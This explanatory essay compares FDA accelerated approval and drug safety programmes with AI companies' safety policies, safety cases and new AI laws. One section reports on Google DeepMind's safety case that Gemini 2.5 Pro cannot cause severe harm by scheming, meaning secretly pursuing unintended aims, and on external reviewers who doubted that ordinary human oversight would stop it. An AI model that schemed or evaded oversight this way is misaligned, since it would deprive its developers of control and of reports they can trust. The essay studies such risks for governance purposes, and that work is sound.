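To win ordinary approval, a company has to show that its drug improves how patients feel, function or survive, which can take years. Since 1992 the FDA has offered a faster route for serious diseases that lack good treatments:

1. The company measures a *surrogate endpoint*, a marker that stands in for the real benefit. Shrinking tumours, for example, may stand in for longer survival. An early clinical result can serve the same purpose.
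2. The FDA decides whether the effect on the marker is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit.
3. If so, it approves the drug and requires a *confirmatory trial*, with dates for its completion.
4. The company sells the drug while the trial runs.
5. If the trial confirms the benefit, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one. If the trial fails, the FDA may withdraw the approval, but the law does not oblige it to.

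Protection against a useless drug therefore depends on the later trial and the FDA's willingness to act on the result. The agency's main drug centre approved 307 drugs this way between 1992 and 2023, according to *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025), a report from the US health department's inspector general. Neither the law nor the FDA defines "reasonably likely".

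The approval of eteplirsen in 2016 shows how loosely the FDA can apply its standard for approving a drug on a marker thought likely to predict benefit. Eteplirsen treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease, and the marker was the level of a protein that patients lack. The FDA's review team thought the increase in the protein was too small to predict a benefit, and outside advisers voted 8 to 6 that the evidence was insufficient. The head of the drug centre overruled the team, partly because the company might otherwise run out of money for research. The confirmatory trial was due in 2021, but eight years after the approval it had still produced no evidence of benefit. By then the FDA had approved three more drugs for the disease on the same marker. The reviewer of one of them saw no clear evidence that it met the standard, but felt bound by the earlier approvals.

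### Makena's two trials

Makena was a weekly hormone injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth too early. In a trial published in 2003, the drug cut the rate of births before 37 weeks by about a third, and monitors stopped the trial early because the result looked good. The trial was too small to show whether the babies were healthier. The FDA's reviewers remained doubtful through two rounds of review, but on 3 February 2011 the agency approved the drug on condition that the company complete a second trial.

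That trial enrolled 1,708 women, almost four times as many as the first:

| Outcome | Makena | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Birth before 35 weeks | 11.0% | 11.5% |
| Birth before 37 weeks | 23.1% | 21.9% |
| Serious illness or death of the newborn | 5.6% | 5.0% |

Chance could easily have produced any of these differences. For births before 37 weeks, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 12% reduction to a 28% increase, so a reduction of a third was very unlikely among these women.

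Covis, the company that by then owned Makena, replied that the second trial had enrolled the wrong women. Doctors in the United States had already adopted the drug, which made it hard to recruit women there who might get a placebo, and over three quarters of the participants came from other countries. They had fewer risk factors than the women in the first trial. The FDA's drug centre tested this argument by looking for any group that responded differently. It found that Makena had worked about equally well for women at higher and lower risk in the first trial, and that in the second trial it had helped none of the groups chosen in advance. Covis found a possible benefit in 87 women, about 5% of the participants, by using a new measure after the results were in. Both sides agreed that this finding could only suggest a hypothesis for another trial.

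*Presiding Officer's Written Report* (Witten, 2023) summarises the FDA's hearing on the dispute over Makena. One adviser, a statistician, said that no study could prove a drug had no effect, and that doctors were "basically back to square zero". Another abstained because nobody had shown that Makena did not work, although the company had to show that it did. After the second trial, the evidence no longer met even the standard for accelerated approval.

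### Four years to remove a failed drug

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 2009 | The second trial enrols its first woman |
| February 2011 | The FDA approves Makena |
| October 2018 | The trial ends |
| 2019 | The results show no benefit, and advisers vote 9 to 7 for withdrawal |
| October 2020 | The FDA's drug centre proposes withdrawal, and the company requests a hearing |
| August 2021 | The FDA grants the hearing |
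| October 2022 | The hearing takes place, and new advisers vote 14 to 1 against leaving Makena on sale |
| April 2023 | The FDA withdraws approval |

The trial took nearly nine years, and removing the drug took most of another four. The drug centre took about a year to propose withdrawal, and the FDA took ten months to grant a hearing. Witten, who presided over the hearing, then spent about a year preparing for it, including settling disputes over document requests and drafting questions for the advisers. Fortune (2023) reports that the FDA had never before forced such a drug off the market, because other companies had withdrawn theirs voluntarily once the agency made its intentions clear.

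Covis could keep selling Makena throughout. The company said use fell 45% after the second trial's results came out, so many doctors reacted years before the FDA did, but more than half of the use continued. The drug can cause blood clots, depression and allergic reactions, and women took these risks without a proven benefit.

Covis also argued that a third trial would be easier if Makena stayed on sale. Most of the advisers who discussed this thought the opposite, and the patient representative said she would find a way to get the drug rather than risk a placebo. But another adviser feared that women would not volunteer to take a drug the FDA had just withdrawn. Witten expected a trial to be harder with Makena on sale, but thought the decision should rest mainly on the drug's benefits and risks. She also rejected the argument from unmet need. Premature birth is especially common among Black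 women, but she reasoned that an ineffective drug does not help them and may discourage companies from developing a better one.

### How often the promised studies arrive

Makena is an extreme case, so the overall record matters more. Four reviews have counted what happened to accelerated approvals:

- HHS OIG's *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers every approval by the main drug centre from 1992 to 2021.
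- AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), from the American Association for Cancer Research, reports a study of 46 cancer approvals from 2013 to 2017, each with at least five years of follow-up.
- Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, followed 90 cancer approvals from 2012 to 2020.
- Du, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*, counted 161 cancer approvals based on trials with no comparison group.

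| Review | Status as of | Confirmed | Still open | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHS OIG, 278 approvals | May 2022 | Not given | 104 (37%) | 13% |
| AACR, 46 approvals | At least 5 years after approval | 63% | 15% | 22% |
| Naci and colleagues, 90 approvals | November 2024 | 51 (57%) | 23 (26%) | 16 (18%) |
| Du and colleagues, 161 approvals | August 2025 | 71 (44%) | 67 (42%) | 23 (14%) |

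Differences in follow-up time probably explain much of the variation. Du and colleagues included drugs approved shortly before their count, and many of the trials of those drugs could not have finished yet. Where companies had at least four or five years, about six in ten cancer approvals were confirmed, about two in ten were withdrawn, and the rest were still undecided. These figures may not apply to other diseases.

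The inspector general found that 35 of the 104 approvals with unfinished trials had at least one trial past its original deadline, and four were between five and nearly twelve years late. From 2018 to 2021, Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurers, spent more than $18 billion on drugs with late trials. However, the FDA and companies have become quicker to remove cancer drugs that fail. In the study that AACR reports, the time from approval to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6.

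Even a drug whose benefit the FDA has confirmed may not help patients live longer or better. According to Naci and colleagues, the FDA relied on a surrogate again in more than half of cases to judge whether a drug's benefit was confirmed. The ASCO Post's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Demonstrated Benefit Within 5 Years* reports that only 43% of the drugs in the 2013 to 2017 group had improved survival or quality of life within five years.

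Reviewers should become somewhat less confident in a drug the longer its confirmatory trial takes, because a strong effect shows up sooner. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that cancer drugs with a proven survival benefit took a median of 2.15 years to reach regular approval, compared with 3.70 years for the others.

### Lives gained and weak incentives

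The best argument for accelerated approval is that some patients would die waiting for the confirmatory trial. Naci and colleagues estimated that 178,708 older Americans gained about 76,000 years of life in total by getting cancer drugs early instead of after their benefit was confirmed. The additional cost to Medicare was $20.1 billion, or roughly $263,000 per year of life gained. Three approvals accounted for 68% of the gain. Over half of the patients received drugs that had not been shown to extend survival, and 17% received drugs for uses that were later withdrawn.

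The estimate depends on a model that extends survival curves beyond the trial data, so the totals are approximate. But the uneven pattern is plausible, and it supports keeping the pathway. Nobody could be sure in advance which three approvals would matter most, and making every company wait would have harmed the patients those three drugs helped far more than it benefited the others. The pattern is also a reason to remove failed drugs quickly, since all the drugs have downsides and only a few provide most of the benefit.

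Companies have little financial reason to finish a promised trial quickly under accelerated approval. Suppose a drug would earn $200 million a year and its trial has a 60% chance of success. Under ordinary approval, a company that finishes the trial two years sooner gets two more years of sales if the drug works, worth $240 million on average. Under accelerated approval, the drug is already on sale, so finishing sooner adds no sales if the drug works and ends sales two years earlier if it fails, for an average loss of $160 million in sales. A good result may still persuade more doctors to prescribe the drug, but a company that expects a bad one gains by going slowly.

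Insurers can restrict coverage of a drug that regulators have approved on the promise of a further study. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, because it cleared protein plaques from the brain. Ten of the agency's eleven advisers had refused to accept the drug's one positive trial as primary evidence that it worked, and the eleventh was uncertain. Medicare then limited coverage to patients in certain clinical trials. In 2024 the company stopped selling the drug and abandoned the promised trial before it could show whether the drug worked. Plaque clearance did have some value as a marker, because a later trial confirmed the benefit of lecanemab, which clears the same plaques.

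### The reform of 2022

More than a year after approval, some companies had not settled the design of their confirmatory trial or enrolled a single patient, according to Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA*, a law firm's account. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to require that a trial be under way before approval, or by a set date afterwards. According to FDA Law Blog's *When Is a Confirmatory Trial Underway or Conducted with Due Diligence* (2025), the agency can also set enrolment targets and milestones, and can withdraw a drug if the company does not pursue the trial with due diligence. A company facing withdrawal now gets a meeting and a written appeal instead of a hearing like the one Covis had. The new procedure did not apply to Makena, because the law exempted cases already in progress.

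The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 defines when a confirmatory trial is "under way". MedPath's *Accelerated Approval* lists three conditions: the trial must have a realistic completion date, enough progress to make that date credible, and patients already enrolled. According to BioSpace's *When Are Confirmatory Trials 'Underway'*, the FDA also considers how the disease develops and whether other treatments exist, and it allows more latitude for some rare diseases.

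In 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration turned down odronextamab, a cancer drug, because the confirmatory part of its trial had not begun enrolling patients. Premier Research's *Accelerated Approval and Confirmatory Trials* notes that patients had other drugs available, which made the refusal easier to justify. It contrasts odronextamab with tofersen, a treatment for an inherited form of motor neurone disease, whose confirmatory trial had started before the company applied for approval.

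Starting a promised study before approval turns a conditional approval partly into a staged one. A company that has already recruited patients has spent money and hired trial sites, which is better evidence that it will carry out the study than a promised date is. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal* found that trials begun before approval finished sooner, though companies with promising drugs may be more eager to start early.

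Makena's second trial had been enrolling women for over a year when the FDA approved the drug, so it would probably have counted as under way, but it did not finish until 2018. Enrolment targets and quicker withdrawal of the drug might have helped more than an early start.

The reform also created a council of senior FDA officials to keep decisions consistent. The HHS Office of Inspector General (OIG) recommended that the agency define which applications must go to the council, but the FDA disagreed, and OIG closed the recommendation as unimplemented in May 2026. Confirmatory trials can also reveal harm. In June 2026, IntuitionLabs' *Accelerated Approval Confirmatory Trial Status 2026* reported that a drug for a sarcoma and a lymphoma had been withdrawn after a safety signal in its trial.

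### Europe's yearly renewal

The European Union has a similar pathway, the conditional marketing authorisation. The drug must address an unmet medical need, its expected benefits must outweigh its risks, and the company must be likely to supply the missing data. The authorisation lasts one year. To keep selling the drug, the company has to apply for renewal and report on the studies it is required to do.

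The American and European systems differ mainly in what happens if the regulator does nothing. An American approval continues until the FDA ends it, while a European authorisation expires unless the authorities renew it. Every delay in the Makena case therefore favoured the company. Under a yearly renewal, regulators would have had to make a decision about Makena within about twelve months of its failed trial.

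But officials can renew an authorisation year after year. Translarna, another drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, received its conditional authorisation in 2014. The EU's medicines agency first recommended against renewal in 2023, and the European Commission did not end the authorisation until March 2025, after several rounds of re-examination. An expiry date forces regulators to decide whether to renew, but they must still be willing to disappoint patients who have no alternative.

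### Safety programmes for dangerous drugs

Since 2008 the FDA has been able to require a safety programme, called a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), for a drug whose risks might otherwise outweigh its benefits. The lightest programmes give patients a leaflet, and others also send information to doctors. The strictest restrict use, for example by allowing only trained doctors to prescribe the drug or only certified pharmacies to supply it, or by requiring patients to have regular tests. The FDA may impose these restrictions only if it would otherwise refuse or withdraw the drug, so approval depends on them.

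HHS OIG's *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data* (2013) examined the FDA's own reviews of 49 programmes:

| Main safeguard | Met all goals | Did not | FDA could not tell | No finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on use | 1 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Information for doctors | 2 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Leaflet for patients | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| All programmes | 7 | 21 | 17 | 4 |

The FDA could confirm success for only one of the 19 strictest programmes. The other 18 may still have been useful, because a programme had to meet all its goals to pass, and companies had submitted three of the unclear assessments too early to show anything. Programmes failed most often because patients or doctors did not know the risks well enough, which may or may not have led to injuries.

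The FDA's inability to find out more is harder to excuse. Almost half of the companies' reports lacked information the agency had asked for, and it had no power to make the companies supply it. Where the inspector general could compare successive reviews, 19 of 22 problems from the earlier review remained in the later one. The law also required the FDA to evaluate the restrictions on at least one drug each year, but it had completed only one evaluation by the end of 2011.

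### Fentanyl and long-acting opioids

One of the strictest programmes covered fast-acting fentanyl, which patients absorb through the lining of the mouth or nose. It is meant for cancer patients who already take strong opioids, and it can stop the breathing of someone who does not take them.

*Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program With Transmucosal Fentanyl* examined prescriptions from 2010 to 2014. Before the programme, 30% of first prescriptions went to patients with no known tolerance to opioids. When it began, that share fell to roughly 23%, a relative drop of about 22%, and it kept falling over the following months. The study cannot rule out other causes, and some patients may have had a tolerance their records did not show. Even so, the programme seems to have removed part of the risk, though many prescriptions still went to patients who should not have had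 the drug. The FDA could reasonably have given the programme partial credit as a safeguard and adjusted that credit as the figures came in.

The HHS inspector general's most recent review of opioid programmes, *FDA's Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2020), was less favourable. It covered fast-acting fentanyl and a larger group of long-acting opioids. The FDA's data suggested that the fentanyl makers were not meeting all their goals. The makers of long-acting opioids repeatedly missed their targets for training doctors. The FDA could not tell whether their programme had reduced overdoses or other harm, because it had no good figures from before the programme began and other efforts against opioid abuse were under way at the same time. Introducing the training in some states first would have given the agency a comparison.

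In 2018 the FDA changed the goals of the safety programme for long-acting opioids so that they measured training instead of harm. Training is easier to count, but the programme can now meet its goals without preventing any overdoses. The inspector general recommended that the FDA make the training compulsory, but the FDA declined. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission made a similar change to its own standards when it dropped the expected date for a waste repository.

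Some opioid makers also ran deceptive marketing that contradicted the warnings in their own programmes, and the FDA had limited power to punish companies that did not meet its requirements. In 2013 the HHS inspector general urged the agency to ask Congress for authority to enforce its requests for data. The inspector general closed that recommendation as implemented in March 2025, but it had only called on the FDA to ask, so the closure does not show that Congress granted the authority.

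## Promised safeguards in AI company policies, safety cases and law

The FDA can refuse to approve a dangerous drug until its maker offers a safety programme. For most of the time that companies have been releasing powerful AI models, no agency had that power over them, and developers decided for themselves which safeguards were enough. Many have published policies explaining how they decide. These policies usually contain *if-then commitments*, in which the developer promises to have stated safeguards in place before going further with a model that reaches a stated level of dangerous ability. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that can seriously help someone make a biological weapon until filters block such help.

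### What an if-then commitment asks readers to believe

An if-then commitment is easier for a company to accept because it requires little until the danger is close. But the most dangerous models need the strongest safeguards, and often nobody has invented those yet. A promise to protect such a model "adequately" is at the lowest level of readiness, below even the drawing of the petrol tank switch.

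Some policies add a promise to stop if the safeguards are late, so the reader has to judge whether the company will keep it. Suppose there is a 60% chance that good safeguards will be ready in time. If the company is 90% likely to hold the model back when they aren't ready, the chance of an unprotected release is 4%. If it is only 20% likely to do so, the chance is 32%. As with the installation of the tank switch, no test can establish how likely the company is to hold the model back.

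### Anthropic's promises of 2023

Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research group GovAI, that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the first company to publish a policy of this kind and that 11 others have since adopted similar ones. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) set out AI Safety Levels (ASL), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories.

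| Level | What the model can do | State of the safeguards in September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, but is too unreliable to add much risk | In use |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of being able to copy itself and operate alone | Described in detail, in preparation |
| ASL-4 | Not yet defined | A rough sketch |

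ASL-4 was for systems that nobody had built, whereas a laboratory's highest biosafety level is for germs that already exist. The policy acknowledged that Anthropic did not yet know the right safeguards for such systems. Its sketch included security strong enough to make theft by a government prohibitively costly, which would probably take new research and several years of planning. When it announced the policy, Anthropic said that ASL-4 might also depend on unsolved research problems, such as inspecting a model's internal workings to show that it was unlikely to do something catastrophic.

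Anthropic therefore promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model. It also promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models became too capable for its existing safeguards, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, called the promise to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

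The policy also had a safety margin for the "if" half of the commitment. Anthropic would test a model each time its *effective compute*, a measure of the computing power and improved methods behind it, grew fourfold. The tests were meant to give a warning when the model's effective compute was still one-sixth of the dangerous level. A model that crossed this warning line just after one test could grow at most fourfold before the next, which would bring it to two-thirds of the dangerous level.

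NIH had also written rules for a safeguard that did not exist, the EK3 bacterium. It specified what kind of evidence EK3 would need and did not let laboratories certify their own strains. Anthropic, by contrast, left ASL-4 undefined, and its board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission.

### The third level in 2025

Anthropic dropped parts of its 2023 scheme before they were needed. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that in October 2024 the company replaced the fixed sixfold margin with more general requirements, because the science of testing models was too immature to determine how large a margin should be. In March 2025 it dropped the promise to define the next level's tests in advance, explaining that dangerous abilities do not divide neatly into levels. The same update added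 two thresholds beyond ASL-3 and some detail about the safeguards they would require.

Two months later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the ASL-3 protections switched on. Anthropic had not determined that the model needed them, but it could no longer rule that out. The protections were narrow, covering help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and the theft of the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. They included:

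- programs called classifiers, which check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow class of dangerous information
- further monitoring, with rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses
- a process for repairing weaknesses quickly
- more than 100 security controls, such as requiring two people to authorise access to the weights

A reviewer could give the ASL-3 safeguards real credit because they existed and Anthropic had tested them. The company reported that tests before the release suggested the safeguards substantially reduced successful attempts to get round the model's restrictions. It also expected people to find new weaknesses and called one of the security controls preliminary, so the credit still depended partly on future repairs.

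Earlier that month Anthropic had also narrowed the security standard by excluding sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with the skill to steal a model, from the threats ASL-3 security had to withstand. It argued that dangerous knowledge was more likely to reach many people through a flaw in the public product than through theft by one of a few employees. That is plausible for weapons misuse, but Anthropic changed the standard just before having to meet it, which makes the achievement harder to judge.

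### What Anthropic dropped in February 2026

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force until February 2026, Anthropic publicly committed itself to neither training nor releasing a model that could cause a catastrophe unless it had measures to keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 no longer included that commitment.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
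| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause training or delay release | No general promise to pause |
| Theft of weights by governments | Protection required at a later level | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Models that automate AI research | A case that Anthropic has reduced the risks to an acceptable level | A recommendation that developers make a "strong argument" for safety |
| Help with chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 protections | ASL-3 protections or better |

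Anthropic still makes a narrower promise to delay. If it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate research on a large scale, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. It makes a similar promise for the case where all its close competitors have strong safeguards.

The new version added two kinds of document. A *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists goals. Anthropic says these are not hard commitments, and it grades its progress on them in public. A *Risk Report*, due every three to six months, describes the safeguards in place, how well they work and how much risk remains. It may also describe safeguards Anthropic plans to introduce shortly. Anthropic has to report any noteworthy departure from what the report describes.

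### The company's reasons and its critics'

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials with people took so long that stronger models were out before the results were in. Second, the federal government had shown little interest in safety rules. Third, some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a finding by RAND, a research institute, that security against the most capable governments was "currently not possible".

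The company also argued that if careful developers paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace. It could have kept its promise on paper by making the definition of ASL-4 easy to meet, but said this would have defeated the purpose.

Critics saw Anthropic's revised policy as a broken promise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders now considered AI companies' safety commitments worthless. In a second post, he wrote that many people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions.

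Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first, because it makes the release of a model with unacceptable risks more likely. They warmed to it after a closer look. They had never thought a pause likely, and a footnote in an earlier version already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was going ahead without equivalent ones. They preferred an honest statement of what the company would do to a promise it would not keep. They also noted that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a pause. But they objected that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that it could have promised a minimum level of staffing or investment for safety.

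The candour is an improvement, but it does not justify the credit that readers gave the earlier promise. Anthropic withdrew the promise because it feared that a careful developer would pause and reckless ones would overtake it, a situation that the policy says "has not yet arisen". American wildlife agencies are supposed to judge each promised measure separately, and a reader who had done the same in 2023 would have had reason to trust the ASL-3 promise more than the ASL-4 one. The ASL-3 safeguards were described in detail and already under way, and Anthropic later put them in place. It abandoned ASL-4, which it had only sketched, with no known method of achieving it.

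Anthropic has also changed the "if" half of the commitment, revising its threshold for automated research twice since February. Under the July 2026 version, a model does not cross the threshold if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down enough that overall progress stays at its old pace. The company explains that the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration, which it admits has been hard to define.

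### Who decides that the safeguards are enough

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of danger, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI had not worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, so the framework called for halting development of such a model until it had. If OpenAI follows this rule, safeguards that don't yet exist get no credit. The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements, under certain conditions, if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

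The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires the company to write a safety case before the general release of any model that reaches a *critical capability level* for misuse. The safety case has to argue that the company's safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

| Company | What it looks for | Who decides | Who else is involved |
|---|---|---|---|
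| Anthropic, July 2026 | A report on the remaining risk, and whether the benefits justify it | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the trust, which must approve if the case relies heavily on competitors' models posing similar risks |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Reports on the model's abilities and on its safeguards | The chief executive or a delegate | An internal advisory group recommends, and the board may reverse the decision |
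| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | An adequate safety case | The "appropriate corporate governance function" | Varies with the decision |

Each of the three companies is both the applicant and the review body. None of the policies sets a numerical limit on risk like the limit the Atomic Energy Commission set on the temperature of fuel cladding, so each company's leaders decide what "sufficiently", "adequate" and "strong" mean. Anthropic does require an outside review of its Risk Report if a model can automate AI research and the company has removed important information from the public version. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to ask for a review at any time.

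### How a safety case turns tests into a risk estimate

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with one broad claim and breaks it into smaller ones until each is specific enough to check. Engineers in other dangerous industries have used safety cases for decades.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote one for an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. By a novice they mean someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer has to show that the assistant, with its safeguards, adds less than a set amount of expected harm. The argument works like this:

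1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the help a novice would need.
2. A *red team*, people whom the developer pays to defeat its safeguards, tries to get useful answers. The developer records how much time each member spends and how many requests succeed.
3. The developer adjusts the results for safeguards that it tests separately, such as banning accounts.
4. An *uplift model* estimates the harm to expect if the developer never released the assistant, drawing on experts' judgments of how long novices would persist and how likely they would be to succeed.
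5. The model repeats the estimate for the assistant without safeguards, and then with the extra time that the safeguards cost a novice.
6. The difference between the protected assistant and no assistant is the added risk, which the developer compares with its limit.

Suppose the model predicts 2 deaths a year without the assistant, 20 with an unprotected one and 3 with a protected one. The safeguards remove 17 of the 18 deaths the unprotected assistant would add, or about 94%. The protected assistant adds 1 death a year, so it passes if the limit is 2. If real users get past the safeguards faster than the red team did, and the true figure is 5, the assistant adds 3 deaths a year and fails.

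This is a better basis for credit than a statement that experts tested the model and found few problems, because it ties the test result to a decision. But the estimate is only as reliable as the experts' judgments, which nobody can check against a record of catastrophes.

Safeguards can weaken after release as more people attack them, so the case also relies on the developer's promise to keep testing and to fix problems before the risk passes the limit. Clymer and colleagues assume for illustration that a fix takes up to a month, and they require the developer to estimate the harm if the safeguards suddenly stop working for that long. In the example above, a month without protection would add about 1.5 deaths and the other eleven months about 0.9. The total of 2.4 is over the limit, so an assistant that passed its tests would still fail because repairs were too slow. If the developer could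 fix the safeguards within a week, the total would be about 1.3.

In 2012, the D.C. Circuit required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to do a similar analysis of what would happen without a waste repository. The remaining claim in the safety case, that the developer will keep the safeguards in place for as long as people use the assistant, is about certainty of implementation.

### How sure each part has to be

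A safety case contains many claims, and doubts about them add up. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) used Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for judging such arguments, to examine a seven-part fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks. A reviewer needed 99.3% confidence in each part to have 95% confidence in the fragment's overall claim, because the confidence levels for the seven parts are multiplied together. With 95% confidence in each part, confidence in the overall claim would be only about 70%.

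The calculation assumes that the parts are independent and that all of them must hold. A developer can strengthen the case for a claim by supporting it with more than one argument. If two independent arguments each have an 80% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 96%. But arguments about the same model often rest on the same tests, so a flaw in those tests can undermine all of them.

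Barrett and colleagues also tried to make the probabilities less subjective by having language models act as an expert panel. Other people can repeat that procedure, which makes it easier to check, but its estimates can still be wrong. They concluded that putting numbers on confidence was very hard, but that trying was useful because it exposed weak points.

### An outside review of a Google DeepMind case

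In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case on whether its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means secretly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. The company argued that a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to do this, and would also need *situational awareness*, meaning knowledge of what it is and the setting it is working in. Tests indicated that the model lacked the necessary abilities, so the company concluded that it could not cause severe harm by scheming.

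Barrett was one of six external reviewers who then assessed the case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) lists their organisations as the AI Governance Taskforce at Arcadia Impact, City St George's, University of London, and the non-profit SaferAI. Each reviewer spent about a day a week on the review for three months. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft, but was otherwise little involved.

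The reviewers first read the case separately and noted their concerns. They then used Assurance 2.0 to check each step of the argument, looked for ways the model could cause harm that the company had not considered, and built counter-arguments. They praised the case for being clearer than most public justifications for releasing a model, but found serious gaps:

- The case did not define "severe harm". The reviewers had to supply their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion or at least 100 deaths from one incident.
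- It was unclear whether the "model" included the tools, memory and other software around it.
- The case covered "internal deployment" without specifying whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Search.
- The case did not explain which future findings would make it invalid, although the company was working to improve some of the abilities that it relied on the model lacking.
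- The reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the case in deciding to deploy the model.

The reviewers also disputed the claim that severe harm requires great stealth. Google DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from doing severe damage, so it would also stop a less skilled AI system. The reviewers found no threat modelling or case studies to support this. They cited two cases of severe harm in which nobody was hiding anything. A faulty CrowdStrike software update crashed 8.5 million computers in July 2024, and a trading error at Knight Capital cost more than $460 million in 2012 after faulty code went live.

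The Knight Capital and CrowdStrike failures were both accidents, so they do not show how easily a scheming model could cause one. Knight Capital's loss was also less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. CrowdStrike is still a good counterexample, because one bad change passed ordinary checks and did enormous damage. Google DeepMind's safety case is formally about what the model cannot do, but it also gives full credit to one safeguard, human oversight, based on an analogy.

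The reviewers' findings mean that a decision-maker could not tell from the safety case how widely the company could safely use Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they do not show that the model was dangerous. The review took about four months of one person's work, which costs little compared with developing such a model, and it was possible only because the company had published its argument. METR, an independent evaluator, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports.

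### What the EU code, California and the White House ask for

Governments have begun to build on the company policies. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, gives them one way to show that they comply. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to large developers of frontier models. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence dates from 29 September 2026.

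| | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary, but supports compliance with a binding law | Binding | Voluntary |
| Can planned safeguards count? | In a plan for future models, but the developer may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable | A company can include them in its published framework | The accord consists of controls that companies agree to set up |
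| Proof | A report to the EU's AI Office on the safeguards in use, their limits and why the risk is acceptable | Published summaries of risk assessments | Checks by an internal team and an outside auditor |
| Required level of safety | Acceptable risk, by the developer's own criteria, with a safety margin | None | None |

The EU code is the strictest of the three about untested safeguards. A developer's framework must describe the safeguards the developer expects to need as its models reach higher levels of risk. But before putting a model on the market, the developer must judge the risk acceptable and justify that judgment to the AI Office. Safeguards must hold up against people who try to defeat them. The safety margin must allow for the chance that safeguards work less well than expected, which amounts to giving them partial credit, although the code doesn't specify how much. The code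 also calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions such as when the developer cannot find a qualified one.

SB 53 lets a company choose its own safeguards but requires it to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company assesses catastrophic risks, applies safeguards, reviews whether those safeguards are adequate before releasing a model, and uses outside parties to assess them. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. This improves certainty of implementation, because omitting a promised safeguard breaks the law. It does much less for certainty of effectiveness, since a company can comply with a framework full of weak safeguards.

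A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic voluntarily did much the same when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. It meets its duties under laws like SB 53 through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so California can't necessarily enforce a promise made in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

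*Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the accord's six signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Companies should have controls that monitor what their models can do and stop them from breaking into other systems. An internal team should check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor should check again, and a committee of independent directors should make sure any problems get fixed.

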